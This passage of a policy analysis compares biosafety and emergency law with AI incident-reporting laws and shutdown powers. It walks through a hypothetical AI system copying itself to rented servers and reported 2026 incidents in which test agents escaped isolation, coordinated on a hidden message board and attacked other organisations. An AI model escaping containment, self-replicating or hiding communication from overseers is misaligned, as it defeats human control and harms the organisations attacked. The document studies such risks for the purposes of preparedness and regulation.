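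AI developers often rent computers from cloud companies, so responsibility is split, as it was for the Pirbright drains. The developer may control what its system is allowed to do, while the cloud company controls the machines and the network. A law that put duties only on the developer could leave nobody looking after the connections between them. It could avoid this by requiring the two companies to agree in writing, before work starts, who monitors each connection and who pays to fix it.

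### From the laboratory to the AI developer

Some AI laws already impose parts of what follows, but the comparison here is with the full set of duties on a laboratory.

| Duty on a laboratory | Nearest duty on an AI developer | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Classify work by hazard | Classify models by what they can do or help people do | Partly: most of the evidence comes after training |
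| Get permission before starting | Get permission before training, internal use and release | Partly: the first decision would rest on little evidence |
| Contain the organism | Secure the model's files, limit its network access and monitor it | Poorly: no agreed standard |
| Help prepare an off-site plan | Agree with officials and cloud companies how to trace and shut down copies | Fairly well, though the "site" has no fixed surroundings |
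| Report accidents at once | Report escapes, thefts and loss of control | Well, if the developer notices them |

Classification is the first difficulty in applying this approach to AI. A virologist who changes one gene usually knows much about the original virus and its relatives. An AI developer can predict roughly how more data and computing power will improve a model's general performance, but not whether the model could help design a pathogen or break into a power company. Tests after training help, but they can miss an ability if the testers do not know how to draw it out or if the system behaves differently during tests.

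The difference is partly one of degree, since experiments on viruses also have unexpected results. Biosafety law deals with this by revising the classification as evidence arrives, and a law on AI could do the same. Before training, the authority could assess the size of the project and the security of the computers, much as biosafety authorities approve laboratory premises. It could decide again after the tests, before the developer's staff used the model widely, and a third time before release. If the law followed the European rule on doubtful cases, a new model would start at the strictest level and move down as evidence allowed.

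Developers would object that most models turn out to be far less dangerous than a class 4 virus, and that waiting up to 90 days for each decision would put them behind foreign competitors. This objection is reasonable if the rule covers every new model, but weaker if only the few largest projects start at the top level. However, a threshold based on size would miss a smaller model with a dangerous specialised skill, such as designing viruses.

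Seveso III can measure hazards in tonnes because a site with 50 tonnes of chlorine is generally more dangerous than one with 5. Tonnes have no useful equivalent for AI models, because one copy can become thousands. An inventory would also reveal the theft of a chlorine tank but not of a model, because the original would still be on the developer's computers. Viruses multiply too, but they need living hosts, while an advanced model needs large numbers of specialised chips. Relatively few companies rent out such chips, and an off-site plan could name them, which gives the authorities some leverage. They would have less if developers found ways to run equally capable models on ordinary computers.

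Many developers also release models on purpose, and some let anyone download them. European biotechnology law treats deliberate release separately from containment. One law requires an environmental risk assessment before a modified organism goes on the market, and the contained-use directive generally stops applying once it is there. AI law needs a similar distinction. In case B, the attackers might be using a model that its developer had contained perfectly and then released, in which case a duty to prevent escapes would have made no difference.

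The lack of a containment standard may be the hardest gap to fill. The European directive can require filtered air and an airlock because engineers know how to test whether they work. Obvious measures for AI include cutting off internet access, limiting a system's tools and monitoring what it does, but no agreed table shows which measures are enough for which model. A regulator could require a developer to "contain" its system but could not tell an inspector what to check.

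In July 2026, AI containment failed when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A duty to report accidents "immediately" would have achieved little in those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it had anything to report. An accident-notice rule for AI would therefore also need to require operators to keep records of what each system does and check them for signs of an escape.

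## AI laws that create preparedness duties

Several AI laws passed since 2024 give developers duties similar to those of a laboratory. Developers must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to a government office. The laws are much vaguer about what the office must do when it receives a report.

### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year count as "large" and have extra duties.

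The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
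- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

These items closely match the three test cases, which is rare in preparedness law. Case B is the least certain match, because the second item might not apply if human attackers supervised the AI agents, and the output that factories lose in a blackout is not clearly property damage.

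SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they test for dangerous capabilities, what precautions they take, how they protect unreleased models from theft and how they respond to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its models. The developer must review it every year and can face a penalty for not following it. This is a duty to plan, but the developer largely decides what the plan contains. SB 53 sets no minimum precautions, whereas European biotechnology law specifies which laboratories need an airlock. SB 53 also doesn't require anyone to rehearse the plan.

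Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. These summaries could be the most useful documents the state receives for case C, because they cover systems the public has never used. OES must keep them confidential. The law requires OES to review incident reports, but not these summaries.

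### What counts as an incident

SB 53 covers a wide range of risks but a much narrower range of incidents. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to OES within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numerical values that training produces), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
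3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The first three kinds of incident are reportable only if harm has happened. In case C, nobody has been hurt, so the escape is reportable only if the system deceived its developer. A system that copied itself through a network connection left open might not have deceived anyone. In case A, SB 53 would not require a developer that noticed a group designing a pathogen to report the group until the harm occurred, although the developer could call the police at any time.

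The 24-hour rule has the same weakness. If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the event must already be a critical safety incident, the rule applies only after some harm has occurred, unless the model has practised deception. The rule also doesn't name OES as the authority to tell, so the emergency office might hear about the most urgent cases later than the police.

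Employees can report a danger earlier than their employers are required to. California law protects staff responsible for these risks if they report to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority with reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovered the copies in case C could qualify for this protection before anyone was hurt.

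The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only large ones face this penalty. A well-funded new company with little revenue could train a frontier model and break the reporting rule without being fined under this law.

After reviewing a report, OES may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual report with anonymised totals. SB 53 does not require OES to investigate an incident, warn possible victims or write an emergency plan, and gives it no power to stop a system.

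### California's infrastructure analysis

A year earlier, California gave the same office a duty to assess AI risks. The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), or SB 896, requires OES to analyse, "as appropriate", threats that generative AI poses to the state's critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. OES must also give the Legislature a high-level summary every year.

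The work began under an executive order of September 2023, according to the *SB 896 Signing Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024). Because it is now required by statute, a future governor cannot end it simply by revoking the order. However, the words "as appropriate" let OES decide how much analysis to do, and the statute does not require the Legislature to act on the summary.

SB 896 fits case B well. It covers case A only if the outbreak threatens infrastructure such as hospitals, and case C only if the escaped system might attack something. It may also make OES more useful as a recipient of incident reports. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the office contains California's Cybersecurity Integration Center, which coordinates the state's cybersecurity work and shares information with other organisations. OES could use the reports it receives under SB 53 to update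 the infrastructure analysis, and the centre could warn power companies, but neither law requires OES to connect the reports to the analysis.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with agreed amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53 (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones (IAPP, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). The final version lowered these maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

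The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word, so it has the same gap in case C. Its main change is the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which makes it easier for a company to argue that it was still investigating.

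Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large developers fund the office and must give it three contacts. This addresses two weaknesses of earlier preparedness laws, which were that duties came without funding and officials didn't know whom to call. However, the contacts only have to answer inquiries about the Act, and nothing requires any of them to be available at night. The office can also write rules, though these could not easily fix a flawed definition in the statute.

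Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), incident reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and to the Attorney General. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Reporting starts in January 2027. The act uses the same 72-hour deadline and covers the same four kinds of incident.

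Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law and its own framework, and to assess its internal controls. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. An audit would probably catch a company that had stopped doing the tests it promised, but a company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

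The emergency agency receives a redacted copy of the audit. Like OES, it must review incident reports but has no duty under the Act to prepare a response. Choosing an emergency agency still has an advantage, because its staff already work with police, hospitals and power companies. New York's office may find it easier to question a company about its internal controls, but harder to organise help after an attack.

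### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate and secure these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

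The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 turns this into specific steps. A company can follow the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, and one that does not sign must show compliance in another way. Under the Code, the first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying out its own weights. This is the clearest rule for case C in any of these laws, because the duty to report applies even if nobody has been hurt. However, the Code is voluntary, and a company could still dispute whether a harmless escape meets the Act's binding definition of a serious incident.

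The Code also calls for something close to horizon scanning. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, a company must set risk tiers based on what its models can do, with at least one tier beyond any current model, and estimate when its models might exceed the highest tier. Authorities could then plan before the capability arrives. Such an estimate could have helped the officials who assess Britain's national risks, who had to work largely without the companies' information. But the Code binds companies, so it cannot make a national emergency ministry read the estimate or plan around it.

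Article 73 of the Act also makes providers of high-risk AI systems, which include tools for hiring staff or controlling infrastructure, report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Accounts conflict on whether it also postponed Article 73. The article is in a later chapter than the main high-risk requirements, so its original start date of 2 August 2026 may still stand. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the same chapter as the postponed requirements, and until they apply it is hard to say which providers would have to report. Article 73 therefore probably has little practical effect before December 2027. The delay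 does not affect frontier developers' separate duty under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Article 55 and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations (presumption) |
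| Extra duties above | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $500 million revenue | No revenue threshold |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 or 5 days for the incidents above; other limits for other harms |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate rule |
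| Case C, no harm yet | Only if the system deceived its developer | Same | Same | Probably, under the Code |
| First annual report on incidents | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 | – |

The American thresholds may become outdated, since developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, starting by 1 January 2027. This duty does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which needs the most work. The annual reports in New York and Illinois can include recommended changes to any part of each state's law.

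### Federal bills and pre-emption

The most ambitious federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) introduced in September 2025. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes how it would work. Before deploying an advanced system, a developer would have to give detailed information about it, including its data, weights and architecture, to a new evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The programme would study loss of control, use in weapons, threats to infrastructure and whether the system could lead to superintelligence. Within 360 days, Congress would receive a detailed recommendation for permanent federal oversight, which could include licensing or a new agency.

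This chain goes further than the state laws because the recipient would have to evaluate what it received and make a recommendation. The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience handling dangerous secrets. It would need that experience because each set of model weights it held would be another copy that spies could steal.

MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, published the piece, but the views are the author's own. The author strongly supports the bill but criticises it for starting at deployment, because a developer would not have to disclose anything before training a system or using it internally. The escape in case C could happen before deployment, so on this point the bill is weaker than SB 53, which requires summaries of risk from internal use. The author also wants the final recommendation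 to cover systems built abroad.

The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it becomes law first. The Springfield Business Journal reported that Pritzker, when he signed the Illinois law in July, complained that Congress and the President had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. The White House has instead tried to limit state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, it threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money, according to IAPP. An executive order cannot repeal SB 53, and Zhang and colleagues note that pre-empting such laws generally takes an act of Congress. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next Congress, so a bill that only removed state rules would probably struggle. A bill that imposed strict federal duties would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

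All three states would let a developer comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document with reporting standards at least roughly as strict as the state's own. New York would still require developers to send it a copy of every report at the same time as they sent it to the federal authorities, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that included independent audits. The state duties would therefore remain if Congress passed a weak rule without pre-empting state law.

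### Two incidents in 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not realise until 20 July that they were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

Only SB 53 and the European rules were in force. Nobody was reported injured, and the known damage did not approach $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident under SB 53 could apply. The agents had clearly got around a control. It is less clear whether they used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer", since passing messages on a hidden board may be concealment or just the use of a channel that nobody had closed. The exception for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because the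 test was about hacking, not deceiving the company. A cautious lawyer would have filed a report, but SB 53 does not clearly require one. If a report was required, it was due by 4 August.

Under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, a five-day limit running from 20 July would have ended on 25 July. But the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, so the duty would be much clearer if the agents ran on a model OpenAI had already released in Europe. It is unclear from OpenAI's published report whether the company also filed one with California. SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so an outsider could not find out through a records request.

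Even a prompt report would have reached OES a week after the attack ended. It could not have helped Hugging Face, which already knew about the attack, but OES could have passed it to federal investigators, and the office's cybersecurity centre could have told other companies what to look for in their own records. That would have been useful because agents that break into one company may have tried others.

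The victim of the second incident may have had more to gain from a report. The incident involved access in June to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it on 10 September. The state deadlines would not have covered the first delay, from June to August, because they start only when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, and none of the state laws penalises a developer for failing to look for incidents.

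In the second delay, the report would have been late under either a 72-hour or a five-day limit, whichever day in August OpenAI learned. Even if that was 31 August, the 72-hour limit would have expired on 3 September and the five-day limit on 5 September. The report would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI learned on or after 26 August.

But probably none of these laws required a report. Unauthorised access to a health portal counts as one of SB 53's four kinds of incident only if the system also deceived OpenAI and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Article 55 concerns systemic risks in the European Union, so it may not cover an intrusion in Australia. Australia's data breach rules require the organisation that holds the personal information to notify others of a breach, which it cannot do if it has not detected the breach.

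If OpenAI had reported to California, OES would have had no obvious way to reach the Australian officials who needed to know. SB 53 lets OES send reports to the federal government but does not mention foreign governments, so federal officials would have had to contact Australia. New York's office will be able to send reports to "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include an Australian agency. Once notified, Australian officials could have closed the weakness, checked which records the intruder had seen and told the patients.

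### Whether anyone can act on a report

Mengesha and colleagues object that a reporting duty assumes a government able to act on the report, and this objection applies to all these laws. Each new rule also adds another situation in which the government has to respond. On this view, SB 53 could leave California less prepared than it appears, with a legal right to be told about an escaped AI system but no team to respond.

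The laws' wording gives the objection some support. In its findings, the California Legislature says that reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". The New York State Senate copied the passage but kept only "monitor effectively". New York's version describes both laws more accurately, because neither sets up a government response.

Still, reports have uses that don't depend on a response team. A report can warn the next victim, as it might have done in both incidents. It also gives planners real events to base scenarios on, instead of imagined ones. A developer that knows it must explain an escape to an attorney general may spend more on preventing one. New York and Illinois also fund some of the needed capacity by charging developers for the cost of running the states' offices. Collecting reports before an agency is fully staffed makes sense because they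 would provide the evidence to justify paying for it.

The objection is strongest in the first hours of case C, when a report is useful only if the person who reads it can reach a cloud company and somebody with authority to act. A longer list of reportable incidents would not fix that. The recipient should also be required to have someone on call, decide within hours which agency leads, warn anyone at risk and record what it did. European biotechnology law already imposes one of these duties, requiring a government that learns of a laboratory accident to alert any other member state the accident could affect. A similar provision in SB 53, together with a definition that covered the Medicare incident, would have required California to ensure that Australia was told.

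## Emergency powers: what a government could lawfully do in time

In case C, the most useful response to a report would probably be to cut off the computers running the copies. The cloud company that owns them may do this willingly. If it refuses or hesitates, the government needs a law that lets it order the company to act. Britain has a very broad emergency power that ministers have apparently never used. The United States has many narrower ones, and Congress wrote none of them with an escaped AI system in mind.

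### Britain's general power

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the government make emergency regulations, temporary laws that take effect before Parliament votes on them. The King normally makes them through an Order in Council, a formal order that ministers prepare. If arranging an Order would cause serious delay, a senior minister, such as the Prime Minister or a Secretary of State, can make the regulations alone.

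Section 21 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* sets three conditions:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur
- new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect or effect of it
- the need for them is urgent

It is debatable whether case C meets the first condition, which requires a threat of serious damage. If it does, urgency is easy to show. Suppose three copies each run on one rented server and their number doubles every 12 hours. There would be 12 copies after one day and 192 after three days. At $20 an hour per server, 192 copies would cost about $92,000 a day, so lack of money might slow their spread. A bank or card company might also notice the payments before anyone noticed the software.

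Whether new rules are necessary depends on what other powers the government has. They count as necessary if relying on existing law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough, or if officials cannot find out in time whether existing law applies. This last ground is unusually helpful for AI, because government lawyers could easily spend the first night trying to work out which laws apply. But if the cloud company has already agreed to close the accounts, ministers would struggle to show that they need regulations.

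Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. They can let a minister give written or spoken orders, ban specified activities, require a company to act, and confiscate or destroy property with or without compensation. A minister could therefore order a cloud company to close certain accounts, hand over its records and stop running a particular model.

The Act also requires the regulations to be proportionate and compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. They cannot impose military service, ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create prison sentences longer than three months. They must specify the nations or regions where they apply and require a minister to appoint a coordinator for each. A coordinator is useful in a flood, but mostly adds administrative work when the emergency involves software running in several places at once.

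The minister must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable. They lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case. Parliament can also amend or cancel them. If it is away for more than five days, it has to return. Ministers can make new regulations when the old ones lapse, so the 30-day limit applies to each set of regulations, not to the emergency as a whole.

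### A power that ministers have left alone

Eagle told the National Resilience Committee in July that she did not think ministers had ever used the emergency powers "in this form", and Hargreaves agreed. He traced the powers to the Emergency Powers Act 1920, which made First World War regulations permanently available. Governments declared emergencies under the 1920 Act 12 times, nearly always because of strikes.

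The government did not use the 2004 Act for Covid-19, though the pandemic looked like the obvious occasion for it. It took the Coronavirus Act through Parliament in six days in March 2020 and imposed the lockdown in England under a 1984 public health law. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that ministers had known about the problem for too long to use the 2004 Act. Some lawyers disagreed, and section 21 of the Act does not require an emergency to be unexpected.

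The choice also affected parliamentary scrutiny. Ministers made the English lockdown regulations on 26 March, but MPs did not debate them until 4 May. Under the 2004 Act, the regulations would have lapsed in early April without the approval of both Houses. Ministers may have preferred the 1984 law because it was legally safer, because it placed fewer requirements on them, or both.

Covid-19 therefore shows that a government may leave a general power unused even in a severe emergency, especially if it has a more specific one. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Britain has no AI equivalent of the 1984 public health law. In case C, Part 2 might be the only power broad enough, but the minister would be using it for the first time, in a few hours, against a company with good lawyers. Six days is very fast for a new Act of Parliament, but 12 doublings could occur in that time in the invented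 example.

### American emergency statutes

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets the President declare an emergency but grants no powers itself. A declaration lets the President use powers in more than 100 other laws, and the President must specify which ones. Declaring an emergency can take only as long as signing a document. The emergency lasts until the President ends it, Congress terminates it by joint resolution, or a year passes without the President renewing it. The President can veto the resolution, so Congress may need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency over the President's objection.

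| Law | What it lets the President do | Use in case C |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Block property and transactions with a foreign interest | Arguable if the threat comes largely from abroad |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, allocate services, demand some information | Arguable for information, weaker for a shutdown |
| Stafford Act | Send federal money, staff and equipment | Helps states but cannot command a cloud company |
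| Communications Act, section 706 | Close wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | Not available in peacetime |

IEEPA is the most powerful of these laws for dealing with companies. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. If foreign spies had helped the system escape, the President could probably invoke IEEPA. If a Californian developer's system had copied itself to computers in Virginia without anyone's help, there would be no foreign connection. Copies running in London might count as one, but a court could still find that the threat began in California.

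A president has already used IEEPA on cloud companies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered rules under it that would make American providers check the identity of foreign customers, and the Commerce Department published a draft in January 2024. The order rests on an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Obama declared in 2015 and his successors kept renewing. But IEEPA doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". This exception helped TikTok and its users block restrictions in court in 2020, and someone could argue that a model's weights qualify.

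The Defense Production Act dates from 1950 and does not require an emergency declaration. Its main power lets the President make companies fill government orders before others. The President can also allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. In theory, the President could allocate the rented chips to the government, taking them away from the escaped system. But Congress intended the power for shortages of things like steel, and a judge might consider this use a pretext.

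The Defense Production Act's information-gathering powers are a better fit for advanced AI. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, used them to make developers report on their largest training projects. Most of the Act is temporary. The 2018 renewal ran only to September 2025, so the powers have since depended on further extensions.

A Stafford Act declaration lets the President direct federal agencies to help a state, for example by sending engineers or generators. This would be valuable in case B, but in case C the engineers would still need the cloud company's permission to access its machines.

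The President could not get around these limits by claiming a general power to act in emergencies. President Truman tried this in April 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than two months later because no statute had authorised the seizure.

### Case C, hour by hour

Suppose a developer in California discovers that an unreleased system has copied itself to rented computers in Virginia, near London and in a third country. Nobody has been hurt. The times below are assumed, to show when each power would be needed.

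| Time | Step | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Developer must tell the national government | Missing | Missing |
| Hour 1 | Cloud company may close the accounts itself | Clear: its contract | Clear: its contract |
| Hour 3 | Officials may demand customer records | Arguable: needs a suspected crime or emergency regulations | Arguable: needs a suspected crime or the Defense Production Act |
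| Hour 6 | Officials may order an unwilling company to cut off the copies | Arguable: Part 2 | Arguable with a foreign link; otherwise close to missing |
| Hour 12 | Officials may have copies abroad cut off | Missing | Arguable for American companies; missing for others |
| Day 7 | The order stays in force | Only if Parliament approves | Usually, unless a court or Congress stops it |

At hour 0, no federal or British law clearly requires the developer to call anyone, though California's law might eventually require a report to the state if the system had deceived its developer. The developer could still call the British government's AI Security Institute or the FBI. The cloud company probably has no duty to report either. British cybersecurity regulations make cloud companies report incidents that substantially affect their service, and an AI system that pays its bills does not disrupt that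 service.

In the first hour, the quickest legal route is for the developer to telephone the cloud provider, which requires no government action. Cloud contracts normally let the provider suspend a customer for fraud or for endangering others, so a call might be enough. Finding the right accounts would be difficult, because cloud companies generally do not look inside the machines they rent out. The developer would have to tell them what to look for, such as unusual network traffic or the time of the first transfer.

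*Hour 3.* If the provider does not cooperate, police in either country can ask a court for its records, but only if they suspect a crime. Nobody knows yet whether the system escaped on its own or a thief took it, and suspected theft or payment fraud would justify a warrant. The legal basis weakens if investigators conclude that no human was involved. American law also lets a provider hand over records without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though a cautious lawyer might advise the provider against doing so before any harm has occurred.

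By hour 6, a British minister could sign emergency regulations. The timing depends mainly on whether officials have a draft ready, since the minister must state that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights. The minister must normally consult the devolved governments, but can skip this if the matter is urgent. An American President could sign an order just as quickly, but lawyers would first have to choose between IEEPA, which requires a foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act, which is poorly suited to ordering a shutdown.

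*Hour 12.* Britain's Act covers emergencies that happen abroad, but its regulations apply only in the United Kingdom and nearby waters. A minister could put pressure on a foreign cloud company's British subsidiary, but the subsidiary might not control machines elsewhere. Mengesha and colleagues write that a cut-off is easier "where the compute sits". The United States is better placed because the largest cloud companies are American. Since 2018, American providers have had to produce data under a warrant even if they store it abroad, so the government's power to demand information is much clearer than its power to order a shutdown.

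If a company in the third country owns the computers, both governments have to ask that country for help. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which Britain and the United States have joined, requires each member to keep a contact available day and night. The contact can help preserve evidence, but the treaty does not oblige a country to switch off a computer for a foreign government. China and Russia are not members.

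*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by Chatham House in March 2026, examines how a crisis could lead to global coordination. Mengesha and colleagues list international crisis protocols among the subjects preparedness researchers have covered. A protocol could specify whom to call and what evidence to send. It would work much better if governments agreed on it beforehand, because twelve hours into a crisis is too late to negotiate one.

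### Proposals for a shutdown power

The main British proposal is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would update the country's cybersecurity rules. Its sponsor, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, told the Commons in June that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous data centre, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). Britain has no ready-made shutdown power, but ministers could create one under Part 2 if the conditions were met. Sobel's proposal has the advantage that officials and companies would know about the power beforehand and could rehearse its use.

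The amendment, which the campaign group ControlAI published in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would allow regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" in an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister could order the shutdown of a whole data centre or only the AI systems in it. Even if Parliament passed the amendment, the power would not exist until ministers had written the regulations.

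More than 10 MPs from several parties supported the amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The amendment would also define superintelligence in law as AI systems able to "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". An AI system in case C might only have escaped oversight, so ministers would be unwise to require the other two abilities before acting.

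In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that he called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could compromise critical infrastructure. The government rejected his amendment on the grounds that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere. These are good reasons not to expect a British switch to stop AI worldwide, but they do not explain why a minister should be unable to switch off a copy running near London.

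TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, objects on more practical grounds that a broad shutdown could do more damage than the incident, because large organisations run thousands of connected models and services. It argues that a shutdown power would not have prevented this year's escapes from test environments, which resulted from bad configuration and monitoring. It also argues that companies need to be able to revoke one system's access without disturbing the rest. The article is right about prevention, but a last-resort power is for cases where prevention has failed. Sobel's version would also let the minister target individual AI systems.

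The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support for preparing such a power in advance. They found that the only capabilities the existential scenarios required beyond those for less severe global catastrophes were ways of containing AI's computers, models, deployment and infrastructure. They judged that a government generally could not improvise containment in time. Since the team regards its numbers as illustrative, the findings are a reason to draft and test the power, but much weaker evidence for any particular wording.

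The British government could also draft emergency regulations for case C under Part 2 in advance, without new legislation. Ministers would then have a text to debate on the first night of an emergency.

### What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add

Even without a kill switch, the Bill would give ministers more influence over the companies relevant to case C. According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, it would bring data centres under the cybersecurity regulations that already cover cloud services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would supervise them. The duties would apply to foreign operators that provide data centre services in Britain.

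The data centre rules cover sites whose computers can draw at least 1 megawatt, or at least 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. A server with eight high-end AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so an ordinary site could hold nearly 100 of these servers, and a developer's private site nearly 1,000, without being covered. An escaped AI system might need only one or a few servers.

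The Bill would also let the Secretary of State direct regulated companies for national security purposes. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) described this power as "extensive". The outline from NCSC, Britain's national cyber security centre, also lists new executive powers. If an escaped system threatened national security, a minister could perhaps direct a cloud company to disconnect it. That would make the hour 6 step clearer but could also make Part 2 harder to use, because emergency regulations are less likely to be necessary when another power will do.

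After the summer's AI incidents, the government made some concessions to its critics. On 12 October it said it would explore strengthening the Bill, and that two of its expert bodies were considering how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that further regulations and a consultation with industry would follow.

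Miller's *Cyber security* explains that the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. These words describe case C well, but an escape that has harmed nobody may not count as an incident. Miller, who works for a company that monitors AI agents, points out that near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister replied that he might have to write to her.

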